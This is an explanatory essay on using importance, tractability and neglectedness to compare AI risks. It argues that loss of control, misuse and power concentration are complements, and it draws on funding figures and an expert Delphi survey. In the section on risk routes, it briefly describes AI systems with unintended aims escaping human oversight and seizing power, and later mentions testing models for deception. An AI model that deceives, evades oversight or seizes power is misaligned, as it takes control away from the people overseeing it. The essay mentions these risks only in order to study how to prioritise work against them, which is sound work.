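# Using neglectedness to compare AI risks when safety depends on handling all of them

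## What importance, tractability and neglectedness measure, and when risks are complements

The importance, tractability and neglectedness framework is a method for estimating how much good one more dollar or worker would do on a given problem. Philanthropic funders and career advisers use it to rank problems as different as malaria, factory farming and climate change, and they now also apply it to risks from artificial intelligence. If one AI risk receives far less money than another, a donor might use the framework to decide whether that is a reason to fund work on the first.

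The number of people working on different AI risks can vary widely. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control (research meant to keep AI systems doing what people intend). 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* estimates that a few dozen people at a handful of organisations work on the risk that a few people use AI to seize power. Taken by itself, a gap of that size is a strong reason to favour the smaller field. But humanity has to avoid every kind of AI catastrophe, and the value of preventing one depends on whether another happens anyway.

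### From a checklist to a formula

The framework grew out of GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The project became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2012) started from the hunch that philanthropists had most to gain from choosing their causes better, because they asked the fewest critical questions at that step. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2013) wrote that he hoped to find causes with unusually little philanthropic money and presence relative to their importance and tractability.

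By May 2014, GiveWell's *Narrowing down U.S. policy areas* had set out three criteria for political causes. Importance was the humanitarian benefit a policy victory would bring, tractability was the chance of winning one, and crowdedness was how much advocates were already pushing for the same goals. These were rough judgements, with no rule for trading one off against another. GiveWell conceded that it could not judge tractability wholly apart from crowdedness, or importance wholly apart from tractability, since one needs some idea of what is possible before saying what a victory would look like.

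Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, came upon the quantitative version later that year while working out the value of research on a problem of unknown difficulty. He supposed that one more dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where z is total spending on the problem so far and k is a constant. If B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, the extra dollar is worth kB/z. B corresponds to the problem's scale, k to its tractability and 1/z to its neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt took this match with the informal criteria as some evidence that the criteria were sound.

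That result holds for a sole funder. Where others are paying too, his simplest estimate puts current annual spending, R, in the place of z:

value of an extra dollar ≈ B × p / (R × ln(y/z))

Here p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y, and the logarithm reflects how long the wait might be. Cotton-Barratt applied the formula to nuclear fusion, guessing that annual spending is $5 billion, that the annual benefit would be $1,000 billion, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times what it is today. The annual benefit is then 200 times annual spending. Multiplying 200 by 0.5 and dividing by the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, gives roughly $22 of benefit for each extra dollar.

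80,000 Hours published its own version of the quantitative framework in 2016, according to *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. In a revision described in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, the organisation replaced its qualitative score for tractability with the percentage of the problem that doubling resources would solve. It prefers the terms "scale" and "solvability" to "importance" and "tractability".

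### The three ratios

The philosopher William MacAskill defined the factors in units that fit together, and Plant (2019), in *How should we prioritise among the world's problems?*, writes them as an equation. The questions in the last column below follow 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*.

| Factor | Ratio | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | good done / % of the problem solved | If we solved the problem, how good would that be? |
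| Tractability | % of the problem solved / % increase in resources | If we doubled the resources, what share of the problem would we solve? |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources / extra dollar | How many resources already go to the problem? |

Multiplying the three gives:

(good done / % solved) × (% solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

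Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentage solved and the percentage increase in resources, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The result is the three-factor score, an estimate of the good done by one more unit of resources. These resources can be people or hours of work as well as money.

Invented numbers can illustrate the cancelling. Suppose the world spends $10 million a year on a disease, and ending the disease would save 10,000 lives, or 100 lives for each 1% of the problem solved. Suppose also that a 1% increase in spending solves 0.1% of the problem. A grant of $100,000 is a 1% increase, so it saves ten lives, or one for every $10,000. If the world were already spending $100 million and everything else were the same, the grant would raise spending by only 0.1% and save one life.

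Neglectedness, the third factor, causes some confusion because its everyday meaning differs from its meaning in the formula. EA Forum's *Neglectedness* defines it as the amount of resources a problem currently receives, so the most neglected problem has the smallest number. In the formula, it is the proportional increase in effort from one more dollar or person, which is 1 divided by the current amount, so a neglected problem has a large number. 80,000 Hours avoids tiny fractions by scoring on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten. A problem with $10 million of annual spending gets 8 points for neglectedness, and one with $100 million gets 6. Users add the scores for the three factors, which is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers.

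A real comparison can be quite simple. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis and has roughly 100 times as much annual research funding, over $80 billion against $800 million, on the figures in Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*. If deaths are the measure of importance and the two diseases are equally tractable, an extra dollar for tuberculosis research does 100/8, or 12.5, times as much good as an extra dollar for cancer research. (The division and the assumption of equal tractability are not Coefficient Giving's.)

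### Why neglectedness is in the formula

The algebra doesn't require three factors, because tractability and neglectedness can be merged into a single ratio, the percentage of the problem solved per extra dollar, without changing the result. Plant points out that if every dollar achieved as much as the one before it, an analyst would need only the scale of the problem and the cost of solving a given share of it, and current spending would be irrelevant.

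Current spending matters because returns usually diminish as people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives an example from global health. In the 2000s, wider vaccination of children in sub-Saharan Africa could save a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars. Large funders have since taken those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life.

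The standard assumption is that returns diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources brings the same amount of progress. If R is spending, progress is a × ln(R) plus a constant, and the progress from one more dollar is a/R, which is inversely proportional to current spending. A field with $10 million therefore gains ten times as much from an extra dollar as an otherwise equal field with $100 million. Another $10 million would double the first field's spending, while the second would need another $100 million to make the same progress.

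This assumption also lets an analyst keep using one number for tractability. Moorhouse (2024) explains in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* that progress follows a logarithmic curve if importance and tractability stay constant while spending grows. It is easy to make a small mistake when converting between the two common definitions of tractability. If a 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of a problem, then under logarithmic returns a doubling solves about 6.9% of it (10% times the natural logarithm of 2), not 10%.

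In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that returns should be approximately logarithmic in any area made up of many disparate problems, such as a research field or lobbying for a range of policies. If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, output should grow linearly, and he found several cases that look like this. For example, the number of new drugs that US regulators approve has risen roughly linearly while spending on drug development has grown exponentially. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reported the same pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries. This is decent evidence for logarithmic returns in established fields over a moderate range of spending.

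The evidence for logarithmic returns is weaker in young fields, and work on AI risk is young. Cotton-Barratt expected the rule to fail at the very start of a field and again near its end. He cited a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic behaviour in mature fields but a square-root relationship in new ones, though it counted first-rate contributors, which may or may not track progress. If the "few dozen" people working on power concentration number 40, against 1,000 on alignment and control, then under logarithmic returns an extra person in the smaller field achieves 25 times as much as one in the larger, other things being equal. If both fields follow a square root, an extra person in the smaller field achieves only 5 times as much, because the advantage is the square root of 25.

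80,000 Hours notes that returns can increase when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, and a field of 40 people is well inside that range. When returns increase, each new person adds more than the last, so having few people in a field is no longer a reason to prioritise it. Still, 80,000 Hours regards diminishing returns as the norm for broad problem areas, and most arguments from neglectedness depend on some version of the inverse relation between spending and marginal value (the gain from one more unit of resources, given what others already spend).

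### Three routes to an AI catastrophe

A risk route is one way AI could cause a catastrophe. The three that matter most for comparing AI safety work are loss of control, misuse and power concentration. 80,000 Hours lists them as separate problems. It places power-seeking AI systems and extreme power concentration among its core problems, and catastrophic AI misuse among its emerging priorities.

In a loss of control, AI systems with aims their developers did not intend escape human oversight and take power for themselves. Alignment research addresses this risk by trying to give systems the intended aims, while control research tries to stop them from doing serious damage even if their aims are wrong.

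Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause mass harm, as when a terrorist group uses a model to help make a pandemic virus. Work to prevent it includes training models to refuse such requests, restricting who can use the most dangerous capabilities, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Power concentration means one person or a small group using AI to take lasting control of a country or the world. *New 80k problem profile* observes that some people who worry about deliberate power grabs have the chief executive of an AI company in mind, while others have a head of state in mind. Governance work addresses this risk through laws, limits on executive power and outside oversight of AI companies. 80,000 Hours also names technical limits on what people can train AI systems to do.

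### When the value of one success depends on another

The comparison of tuberculosis with cancer is separable, meaning that an analyst can score each problem without knowing the state of the other. Most people saved from one disease do not soon die of the other, so a funder of tuberculosis research can safely ignore progress in oncology. The separation is not perfect, because someone saved from tuberculosis might later die of cancer.

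Catastrophes that threaten everyone are different. If misuse of AI destroys civilisation, alignment research will have saved nobody, because the people it would otherwise have protected will be victims of the misuse.

Suppose for simplicity that there are only two routes to catastrophe, loss of control and misuse, and that what happens on one does not change the chances on the other. A route's survival is the probability of avoiding catastrophe by that route, written s₁ for loss of control and s₂ for misuse. Overall survival, S, is the probability that neither route leads to catastrophe, which is the product of s₁ and s₂.

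Suppose the probability of surviving the risk of losing control, s₁, and the probability of surviving misuse, s₂, are both 0.5, so that overall survival is 0.25. A research programme that raises s₁ to 0.6 raises overall survival to 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30, a gain of 0.05. If the world handles misuse well, with s₂ at 0.9, the same programme raises overall survival from 0.45 to 0.54, a gain of 0.09. The programme improves s₁ by the same amount in both worlds, but the overall gain is nearly twice as large in the second because avoiding a loss of control only helps if the world also survives misuse, and the chance of that is 90% instead of 50%.

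Two lines of work are complements when success in one raises the value of success in the other, as it does here. The value of work on one risk then can't be estimated separately from the other risk. Two donors could agree on everything about loss of control, including its probability, its funding and what the research will achieve, and still value the same grant at 0.05 and 0.09 because they disagree about misuse.

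80,000 Hours comes close to this point in two places. Its quantitative framework acknowledges that a measure of scale would ideally include the spillover benefits of progress on one problem for others, and its career guide suggests asking whether progress on a problem would unlock progress elsewhere. But a spillover changes the other problem. In the example, avoiding a loss of control doesn't change the risk from misuse, which is 0.5 in one world and 0.1 in the other, yet the value of avoiding it differs between the two worlds.

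Neglect therefore affects a comparison of AI risks in two ways. If few people work on power concentration, an extra person there will probably achieve more, which is why the formula includes neglectedness. If few people also work on misuse, and the chance of avoiding a misuse catastrophe is lower as a result, then each step forward on power concentration adds less to the overall chance of survival. Both effects may well be present at once, but the three-factor score for power concentration includes only the first, and a donor can't tell from the size of a funding gap which is larger.

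## Deciding whether a separate score for each problem can be trusted

Most published criticisms of the three-factor score concern facts counted twice, returns that don't diminish, or funders who had good reasons to stay away, rather than complements. Such errors can easily make a score wrong by a factor of ten, whereas the state of misuse in the two-route example changed the grant's value by a factor of less than two. An analyst comparing AI risks should therefore check for these mistakes before working out how the risks interact.

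### What the algebra guarantees

The formula holds whatever the returns look like. The three ratios are rates of change, and multiplying them is an application of the chain rule from calculus:

good per extra dollar = dG/dP × dP/dR × dR/d$

Here G is the good done, P is the share of the problem solved, R is the world's effort on the problem in percentage terms, and $ is the donor's spending. The chain rule works at any point on a smooth curve, even where returns are increasing, so an analyst can include neglectedness without assuming diminishing returns.

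*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the EA Forum, treats the cancelling as a flaw. The author argues that if the middle terms always cancel, they are irrelevant, and one might as well multiply and divide by the number of dragons in Westeros. The author adds that when nobody has worked on a problem, any effort is an infinite percentage increase, which leaves tractability undefined.

The best reply is that people can find out roughly how many researchers a field has and guess what doubling that number would achieve, while few have any idea what $1,000 would do for AI safety. The division by zero is a limit, but the ratios work well enough when the new money is small compared with what others already spend.

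The three ratios can give the wrong answer when an analyst estimates each one without considering the others. Suppose that progress in both the field of 40 people and the field of 1,000 grows with the square root of the number of people. An extra person in the smaller field then achieves 5 times as much as one in the larger field. The ratios give this answer if the analyst notices that doubling the smaller field brings only a fifth as much progress as doubling the larger one, because 25 × 1/5 is 5. An analyst who gives both fields the same tractability gets 25. 80,000 Hours at one time gave the problems it ranked nearly identical solvability scores, which is correct under logarithmic returns and wrong under most others.

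Uncertainty causes a related error. Suppose a donor thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, catastrophe is likelier by default, so solving the problem is worth more, but each bit of research achieves less. Give importance and tractability the values 100 and 1 in the hard case, and 20 and 5 in the easy case. Their product is 100 either way. A donor who averages each factor first gets 60 × 3, or 180, an overestimate of 80%. The exact relation is:

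E[I × T] = E[I] × E[T] + Cov(I, T)

E means the average over the donor's uncertainty, I is importance and T is tractability. The covariance, Cov, measures how much I and T vary together, and is −80 here. When neglectedness is also uncertain, the full expression has a covariance for each pair of factors and another term for all three together. At least one defender of the formula accepts that the factors are correlated and thinks critics have somewhat exaggerated the problem, but concedes that the full expression is too unwieldy to use. A donor can avoid the full expression by multiplying the factors within each scenario and then averaging the results.

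The third ratio equals 1 divided by current effort only if a dollar from the donor raises total effort by exactly a dollar. A $1 grant that persuades other funders to add $2 raises total effort by $3, while one that prompts another funder to withdraw 50 cents raises it by only 50 cents, so two $1 grants to the same field can differ sixfold in how much effort they add. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replace neglectedness with leverage, which is a better name for the ratio because the ratio depends on how much a dollar changes total effort. If the extra $2 would otherwise have gone to work on a different AI risk, the donor has to subtract the loss to that work.

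### One fact counted three times

Scoring importance, tractability and neglectedness separately can count the same fact three times. A problem that few people work on scores well on neglectedness. It may also score well on importance, because a problem that nobody tackles stays serious, and on tractability, because nobody has yet tried the most promising approaches. If having few workers deserves a tenfold bonus and the analyst awards it under all three factors, the problem gets a thousandfold bonus once the factors are multiplied.

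An analyst can correct for this by holding effort fixed while judging the other factors. They can ask how important a problem would be if nobody were working on it, rather than how important it is today, and how easy the next step would be compared with the next step on an equally neglected problem. They have to do this for every problem on the list, or the correction introduces its own bias.

Someone who sticks to the strict definitions is less likely to make this mistake, since importance, strictly defined, doesn't depend on how many people are working on the problem. But analysts often score using the everyday meanings of the words.

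Double counting affects separable problems as much as complementary ones, but correcting for it requires some care with AI risks. When judging the importance of alignment, an analyst should assume that no one is working on alignment but that work on misuse continues as it is. If they assume that no one is working on either, and this lowers the chance of surviving misuse from 0.9 to 0.5, the alignment programme in the two-route example appears to be worth 0.05 instead of 0.09.

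### Two meanings of "neglected"

People use "neglected" to mean either that a problem receives few resources or that it receives fewer than it should. The formula requires the amount the problem receives, but donors usually want to know whether that amount is too small.

Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, finds three definitions of neglectedness in use. A problem might be neglected because more money would let promising projects go ahead, because you care about it much more than society does, or because few people and little money go to it. A donor needs to know whether more money would let promising projects go ahead, but Oesterheld expects that most people in practice look at how much society cares or spends, because these are easier to measure. He argues that it is difficult to infer from spending what promising projects remain, because returns diminish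 at different rates and along curves of different shapes.

The size of the problem is one reason for the difference. *Against neglectedness* compares eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, with building a robust system of global governance. Governance involves far more work, so the easy parts take longer to finish, and an amount of money that would crowd the schistosomiasis field might barely affect governance. A field with 1,000 people working in it could therefore be full or have hardly begun, depending on the size of the problem.

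How useful neglectedness is for choosing where to give also depends on what other funders know. If all the other donors shared your values, knew everything you know, and sent money wherever it did the most good, they would keep moving money until the last dollar did equal good in every field they funded. Some fields would still receive far more than others, but you couldn't use those differences to decide where to give, and the fields with no funding would be the worst choices.

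Real donors are less careful than this, though they often know something you don't. Suppose you score two fields at 100 each for how promising they look. One receives $10 million a year and the other $1 million, so under logarithmic returns an extra dollar seems to do ten times as much good in the smaller field. If other funders avoid that field because of an obstacle you haven't noticed, and the obstacle cuts its true score to 30, the extra dollar does only three times as much good there.

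Defenders of neglectedness can answer that they only mean to compare problems of similar importance and tractability. This answer holds if other funders know no more than you do. If they might know more, low funding is some evidence that the problem is less tractable than it looks.

It helps to ask why a problem receives so few resources. Some reasons are unrelated to how much good a donor could do. People tend to overlook victims who are far away, not yet born or not human, and to ignore dangers with small and uncertain probabilities. But if progress on a problem would win an academic a reputation or serve a government's own interests, and the field is still small, the more likely explanation is that progress is hard. Another EA Forum post, *everything is neglected*, proposes measuring neglect against the donations a person could realistically make instead and the limits of their own moral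 concern. Donors who do this at least have to say what the problem is neglected compared with.

The gap in neglectedness between alignment and power concentration could have either kind of cause. AI companies have a commercial reason to fund alignment research, since customers want models that follow instructions, but much less reason to fund limits on their own power. If that explains most of the gap, a donor can take it nearly at face value. If experienced policy people have looked at power concentration and found little that outsiders could usefully do, the donor should greatly lower their estimate of its tractability. A funder choosing between tuberculosis and cancer research would also have to ask why one is more neglected, even though those problems are separable.

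### Fields that are too small

*A cause can be too neglected*, a forum post by saulius (2020), argues that starting on a problem from nothing takes extra work. While looking at animal welfare, saulius came across baitfish, fish stocking and rodents fed to pet snakes. Seemingly nobody was working on any of them, which at first looked like an advantage. But it also meant that nobody had built up the basic knowledge, everyone at a new organisation would be a beginner, and potential supporters had never heard of the problem. By contrast, a donor who wants to fund a suicide hotline can find people who already know how to run one.

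MacAskill makes a similar observation in a podcast that saulius quotes. He says that returns follow an S-curve, rising at first while people work out where they can contribute. Oesterheld thinks the first $10,000 in most areas probably goes on setting priorities, organising, and projects that turn out to be suboptimal. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argues that a small charity's fifth employee can easily have more impact than its fourth, because a larger team can specialise and spread its fixed costs.

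Set-up costs matter most to a donor who prefers to spread money across fields. Suppose each of five new fields needs $500,000 before it produces anything. A donor who splits $1 million equally among them gets nothing, but giving it all to one field would cover the set-up costs and leave $500,000 for productive work. Michael St Jules, replying to saulius, suggested that neglectedness should refer to an investment of a stated size instead of one extra dollar, since a large grant may cover a field's set-up costs when a small one can't.

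saulius agrees that the formula "remains true by definition no matter what", and that a careful analyst could allow for set-up costs by lowering the tractability estimate. But when returns are accelerating, saulius finds it easier to think directly about what one person could do and what might result.

Political work can have increasing returns too, in this case because a campaign for a law may achieve nothing until it has a majority. *Neglectedness is overrated* cites the abolition of slavery, crediting it to mass mobilisation and to alliances such as the one between Quakers and evangelical Christians. A commenter replied that extra effort on a popular cause isn't wasted on the usual view either, and that the question is whether the same effort would do more on a less popular one. That seems right, but a campaign's supporters would still need to show how close it is to winning.

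Power concentration may be one of these small fields, but it probably has lower set-up costs than work on baitfish, because researchers can draw on constitutional law and on research on corruption and coups. saulius regards set-up costs as only a minor argument against new causes, and thinks the value of learning how promising a cause is can outweigh them.

With increasing returns, earlier spending on a problem makes later spending on the same problem more valuable. This is easy to confuse with complements, where the earlier spending is on a different problem. Separate scores can account for increasing returns, as long as each score reflects how returns change with spending in its own field.

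### When the parts are worth little alone

*Against neglectedness* comes closer to discussing complements when it describes "clustered value" problems, which yield little or no good until everything is in place. Examples are eliminating an infectious disease and developing a vaccine. AI safety would be another if any departure from perfect programming could still lead to disaster. For such problems, the good done per percentage solved is close to zero until the last percentage, which gets all the credit. The author proposes using the average value instead, so that each part of the work gets an equal share of the final benefit.

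The author also concludes that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant to these problems. If a vaccine takes a fixed amount of work, somebody has to do the hard parts eventually, so the first hour of work contributes as much as the last.

This depends on knowing how much work is needed. Suppose nobody knows whether a vaccine will take 100 researcher-years or 10,000, and each doubling within that range is equally likely to produce it. At the start, the step from 100 to 200 researcher-years has about a 15% chance of success. The step from 5,000 to 10,000 has the same chance but takes fifty times as much work. Earlier years are therefore worth more than later ones, even though the work has no benefit until the vaccine exists. Cotton-Barratt's model for problems of unknown difficulty, described earlier, works this way, so neglectedness matters in it even if partial progress has no value.

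The parts of a clustered problem are complements, because each needs the others. In the two-route example, however, the alignment programme raised overall survival even while misuse remained unsolved, and the size of the increase varied with the risk from misuse. It would therefore be a mistake to treat AI safety as a single clustered problem, with alignment, misuse prevention and governance as its parts, and to give each an equal share of the value of survival, since that share would be right only by coincidence.

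Money and people can also be complements within one problem. A reply from 80,000 Hours in the comments on *Against neglectedness* suggests treating them as joint inputs:

effective resources = funding^0.5 × talent^0.5

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function. If funding quadruples and the number of people stays the same, effective resources double, and so does the value of one more person. But in the ordinary score, the new money makes the field look less neglected and therefore a worse place to work.

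*A formalization of negelectness and it’s implications*, an EA Forum post, works through an example with the same function multiplied by 100. The post calculates the outputs and the figure of 158. The other gains follow from its formula.

| Field | Money | People | Output | Gain rate for people | Gain rate for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 100 | 10 | 3,162 | 158 | 16 |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | 30 | 30 | 3,000 | 50 | 50 |

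Malaria nets have more resources in total, 110 units against 60 for work on emissions, so emissions would rank as more neglected on a single measure. That gives the right choice for a donor, whose money does about three times as much there, but a worker should choose malaria nets, where an extra person adds about three times as much. The exponents of 0.5 are only a convenient guess, but the general advice to count money and people separately when one is much scarcer than the other doesn't depend on them.

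Joint inputs correct the score for one problem but don't account for the link between problems. The same post mentions in one sentence that reducing existential risk becomes more valuable as existential risk falls, because the expected value of the future is greater. This is the only criticism here that directly concerns complementary risks, and the post gives no calculation for it.

### Scoring problems when the choice is between projects

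The three-factor score rates whole problems, but donors fund particular projects. A crowded problem can contain a neglected solution, as the EA Forum post *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues. *Against neglectedness* looked at Wikipedia's list of 76 British animal charities and found only four that appeared to focus on factory farming. A donor who scored animal welfare as a whole might have decided that it already had enough charities. A neglected problem may also have no projects worth funding.

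Evidence about returns across a whole field also isn't enough to show whether a separate score for each problem can be trusted. Cotton-Barratt describes logarithmic returns as a large-scale average, suitable for an entire field. People don't solve problems in the best order, so the next project may be better or worse than that average.

It is often better to estimate a specific project's effect directly, by looking at what it has achieved so far, how strong the evidence is, and whether the next grant will buy the same thing as the last. For example, Jason Matheny estimated that a $20 billion system to detect and deflect asteroids would be equivalent to saving lives at $2.50 each. A donor can compare that with the cost of saving a life through malaria nets without knowing what the world spends on asteroids.

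People who favor the three-factor score reply that direct estimates are too hard for problems like technical AI safety. They prefer to estimate how good it would be to solve the problem, how much doubling the number of researchers would help, and how much the world spends now. Critics answer that guessing the effect of 10% more money takes the same knowledge as guessing the effect of a fixed sum. The critics are right about the arithmetic, but other people can at least check a headcount, so the three factors remain useful for deciding which fields to look into.

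An adviser also has to consider the person being advised. *Against neglectedness* argues that a few people account for much of the progress on any problem, and recommends judging each person and cause together. 80,000 Hours replied that its framework already includes personal fit, which can make up to a 100-fold difference between causes. That maximum is four times the 25-fold advantage that a field of 40 people would have over one of 1,000 under logarithmic returns.

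Direct estimates still have to account for the other risks that safety depends on handling. If half the people saved by Matheny's asteroid system would die in some other catastrophe anyway, the cost per life saved doubles from $2.50 to $5. A direct estimate for an alignment grant needs the same kind of adjustment for the chance that misuse causes a catastrophe even if alignment succeeds.

### A checklist

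- Keep the separate scores if the problems are separable and their boundaries aren't arbitrary, each field is past its set-up stage, the new money is small compared with existing spending, and the reason for any neglect has little to do with how much good a donor could do.
- Correct the scores if you can identify the fault. If one fact has raised several factors, rescore them with effort held fixed. If importance and tractability depend on the same unknown, multiply them within each scenario before averaging. If money or people are much scarcer, count them separately. If well-informed funders have stayed away, lower the tractability. If the benefit depends on surviving other risks, as it does for each of the three AI risk routes, multiply the gain by the chance of surviving them.
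- Estimate the effect directly if you are choosing between specific projects, if almost nobody works in the field, or if the grant is large enough to change how the field works. For an AI risk, multiply this estimate too by the chance of surviving the other routes.

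## Defining the routes and estimating their risk, responsiveness and funding

Before using the checklist, an analyst needs a list of problems and, for each one, estimates of how large the risk is, how much it would fall with more work, and how much work is under way. With AI risks, people make many mistakes while drawing up that list.

### Routes and approaches

Misuse is a problem, while alignment research and governance are approaches to problems, though people often list them together. Alignment research mostly addresses loss of control, but governance can address all three routes. A single law could require companies to test whether their models deceive people, restrict who may use a model that can explain how to make a virus, and stop a chief executive from secretly training a model to obey only them.

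Comparing a problem with an approach can badly distort the score. Suppose 300 people work against misuse, of whom 200 work on technical safeguards and 100 on laws. Another 100 people work on laws against the other two risks, so governance has 200 people in total. An analyst who thinks the three risks are equally large might give governance three times the importance of misuse, because good laws would help with all three. Governance has two-thirds as many people as misuse, so it scores 4.5 times as high if the two are equally tractable.

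But laws alone would not fully eliminate any of these risks. If even perfect laws could remove only a fifth of each, solving governance would be worth three-fifths as much as solving misuse, and its score would drop to 0.9 times that of misuse. The 100 people who work on laws against misuse are also counted in both fields, so hiring more of them makes both look less neglected. (All these numbers are invented.) Likewise, no amount of alignment research would bring the chance of losing control to zero, if only because some developers might not use the results.

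The remedy is to compare routes with each other, and then to compare approaches within a route. A commenter on *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* describes causes as clusters of solutions, which people group to suit their planning. 80,000 Hours picks clusters that suit people choosing a career, and Coefficient Giving picks ones in which its grantmakers can specialise. Overall survival depends on avoiding each kind of catastrophe, not on each profession doing well, so alignment, misuse and governance don't work as categories for estimating it, though they may be good headings for a list of jobs.

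An analyst can draw a grid with the three routes down the side and the approaches along the top, and put each person or grant in the cell that fits the work. Some will belong in two cells. For example, someone who tests models for knowledge of bioweapons and for signs of deception is working on both misuse and loss of control.

### Boundaries that inflate a score

Even a list made up only of routes can mislead if the boundaries of each route change from one factor to the next. A common error is to define a problem broadly when estimating its importance but narrowly when counting the effort devoted to it. For example, an analyst might ask how much better the world would be if its most powerful institutions were saner, and then count only the people who describe their work as "improving institutional decision-making". That leaves out everyone else who helps those institutions run well, and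 makes the field look more neglected than it is.

This mistake is easy to make with power concentration. An estimate of its importance could cover every way AI might help a few people dominate the rest, but the "few dozen" people 80,000 Hours counts don't include competition lawyers, election monitors or political scientists who study coups. An analyst can either add those people, with a discount for how little of their work concerns AI, or limit the importance estimate to what the few dozen are trying to prevent. It is usually easier to decide first whose work to count, and then estimate what that work would prevent if it succeeded completely.

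Making the problem bigger can also inflate the score. This error, nicknamed the "cause-stuffing pump", relies on a rule of thumb that problems rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of 100. The rule comes from logarithmic returns. If a problem is ten times less tractable than usual, it takes ten doublings of resources, or about 1,000 times as much, to make the progress that one doubling brings elsewhere. Few problems seem that hard to make progress on, so a factor of 100 looks like a generous limit.

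Suppose a programme aims to vaccinate 100 people who are easy to reach, and the problem is then redefined to include another 100,000 people in a war zone who are extremely hard to reach. Importance rises about 1,000-fold. Hardly anyone works in the war zone, so total effort and therefore neglectedness barely change. By the rule of thumb, tractability falls by a factor of 100 at most, so the score rises at least tenfold, even though the next dollar will still go to vaccinating the same 100 people. Tractability should have fallen about 1,000-fold, because the share of the problem that a dollar solves is now about 1,000 times smaller.

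People can do this without meaning to. "Making sure that AI never leads to an unfair distribution of power" sounds like a natural description of a field, but it covers far more than "stopping an AI-enabled coup", and much of the rest may be impossible for anyone to influence today.

Analysts also overlook contributors they don't know. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* cites rainforest preservation as neglected, with only a few organisations working on it. A commenter replied that this was very wrong, because almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions. Past effort is also easy to miss, especially if people tried an approach and gave up on it.

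Some contributors don't think of themselves as working on the problem. Little money goes directly to research on the causes of ageing, for instance, but much biomedical research helps. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, and lowers its estimate of solvability if most of the useful work is indirect. Counting indirect effort too would also work, as long as the analyst uses the same method for every route. Misuse probably has the most indirect effort of the three routes, since ordinary computer security and public health already protect people from some of the attacks that AI might make easier.

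A last boundary error is to calculate a ratio from part of the spending, such as one country's grants in one year, and assume it holds for the total. Suppose philanthropists give $60 million to alignment and $10 million to power concentration, a ratio of six to one. If AI companies spend another $300 million on alignment and nothing on limiting their own power, the ratio for total spending is 36 to one. These sums are invented, but it is plausible that including company spending would widen the gap, because companies have more incentive to fund alignment than to limit their own power.

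### Baseline risk

The next input is the chance that each route leads to catastrophe if people carry on as they are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) estimated this for many AI risks on a single scale. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several anonymous rounds and see one another's answers and reasons in between. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed every round.

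The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, every rater divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy.

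Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments continue what they are doing and add no new AI-specific measures. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Five stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations, and none fell below 5%.

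None of the 24 categories matches a risk route exactly. The table gives the closest one for each route.

| Route | Closest category | Experts with relevant knowledge | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 84 | 21% | 12% |
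| Power concentration | Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 80 | 18% | 11% |

The three business-as-usual figures are too close together to rank. The 95% confidence interval is 15.1% to 27.5% for misuse and 12.1% to 24.8% for power concentration. The study gives little reason to treat any route as much more dangerous than the others over five years.

The power category includes an unfair distribution of benefits, which is a much wider problem than someone taking lasting control of a country. Pairing its 18% with a few dozen workers therefore combines the importance of a broad problem with the number of people working on a narrow one. The highest figure in the study, 21.5%, is for "dangerous capabilities", which can cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon could fit both this category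 and the weapons category, so adding the dangerous-capabilities figure to either route would count some catastrophes twice.

Subtracting these numbers from 100% also wouldn't give route survival, because the study counts some events as catastrophic that humanity would recover from, such as a cyberattack costing $100 billion. Earlier forecasting tournaments used stricter thresholds, such as 800 million deaths, and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The top of that range is a sixtieth of the panel's figure for misuse. The definition explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The panel's figures are more useful for comparing the routes than for judging how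 likely any of them is to end in disaster.

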